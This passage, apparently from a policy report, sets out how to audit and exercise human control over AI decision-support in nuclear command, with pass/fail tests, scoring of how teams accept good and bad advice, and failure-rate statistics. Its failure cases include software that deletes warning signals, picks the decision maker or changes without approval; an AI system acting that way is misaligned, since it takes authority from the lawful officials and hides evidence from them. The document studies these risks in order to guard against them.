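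Inspectors can carry out the audit without running a new exercise. They list every threshold that determines what officers see, and ask who set it, who approved it and what it implies about the harm of a missed attack compared with that of a false report. They check that the software in use is the version that officials approved. They also pick one past exercise and try to reconstruct from the logs who saw what, minute by minute.

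At least one inspector must be able to read both the software records and any advance orders. If a state kept those orders as secret as Eisenhower kept his, engineers might change a threshold without knowing that a commander's launch authority depended on it, and the commander might not know about the change.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leader removed | Officers accept launch orders only from the lawful holder of authority, and the log shows who that was at each minute | Officers accept an order from whoever answered first, or the software chooses the decision maker |
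| Contradictory AI output | Officers check the sensor data and report the disagreement to the decision maker | Staff pass on one answer and leave out the other |
| Restored line | Officers verify the caller, describe orders already in force and make clear whose orders now count | Crews act on conflicting orders, or staff accept the impostor |
| Suppressed alert | The officer notices the hidden signals in time to report them, and the log keeps them | Nobody looks beyond the empty screen, or the software has deleted the signals |
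| Audit | A responsible official approved each threshold, knowing what it could trigger | Nobody can explain a threshold, or the software changed without a new approval |

If officers in an exercise cannot reach a lawful decision maker before the deadline for launching from the silos, and they hold fire, they have passed the test of control. The result still exposes a weakness on the "always" side of the always/never problem, and the state might fix it with better communications or a named deputy.

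### How to score the results

A fairer score compares how a team treats good and bad advice from the software. Counting only how often officers overrule it would be misleading, because a team that rejects everything would look very independent. For example, controllers could run 20 exercises in random order, 10 with correct advice and 10 with wrong advice.

| Team | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | What the result suggests |
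|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | It approves almost anything |
| B | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | It can tell good advice from bad |
| C | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | It ignores the software |

Team A has a human in the loop in every run, but that person barely changes the outcome. In the earlier example of AI advice during false alarms, the software reduced mistaken launches only if successors rejected more than 80% of its bad recommendations. Team B rejected 90%, which would meet that standard, but ten runs are too few to be sure it would do so again.

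Small numbers also limit what a clean record can prove. If a team fails with probability *p* in each exercise, and the exercises are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

A team with a 5% failure rate would have about a 21% chance of getting through 30 exercises without a mistake. A team with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 without a mistake about 5% of the time, so even after that record, a 1% failure rate would be barely plausible. Presidents and vice presidents will not sit through 300 exercises. Staff and former officials could do most of them and actual leaders could do a few, but the two groups' results might differ.

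The state should therefore decide in advance what happens after a failure. If officers accept even one order from someone without authority, the procedure needs fixing, however many earlier runs went well. If a team accepts one piece of bad advice in ten, the state may need to train the team more, make the display clearer or remove the software's recommendations. Testers should repeat the exercises whenever the software changes, because people who have learned to spot one model's errors may miss those of its replacement.

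### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can compare the texts of the promises and see how states vote, but they usually cannot see advance orders, warning thresholds, the software in use or the results of exercises. They may not even know whether a government has run these tests. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on a suppressed alert would show an enemy how to make an attack harder to notice.

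The Federation of American Scientists warns that rival governments may also have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons. A state could let another inspect its software, then install a different version the next day. An inspector could watch people go through a launch procedure but would not know whether secret orders allowed a shorter one.

Domestic oversight can go further. Legislators with security clearance could read the full results and question the inspectors, who should preferably not report to the command that uses the software. The government could also publish, after a delay if necessary, the number of exercises, the broad types of failure and whether it had corrected them.

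Hart and Goldwater set a precedent in their 1980 report by publishing counts of warning conferences. If similar figures were published for exercises with a missing leader, the public would know that the tests take place, but not whether they are hard enough.
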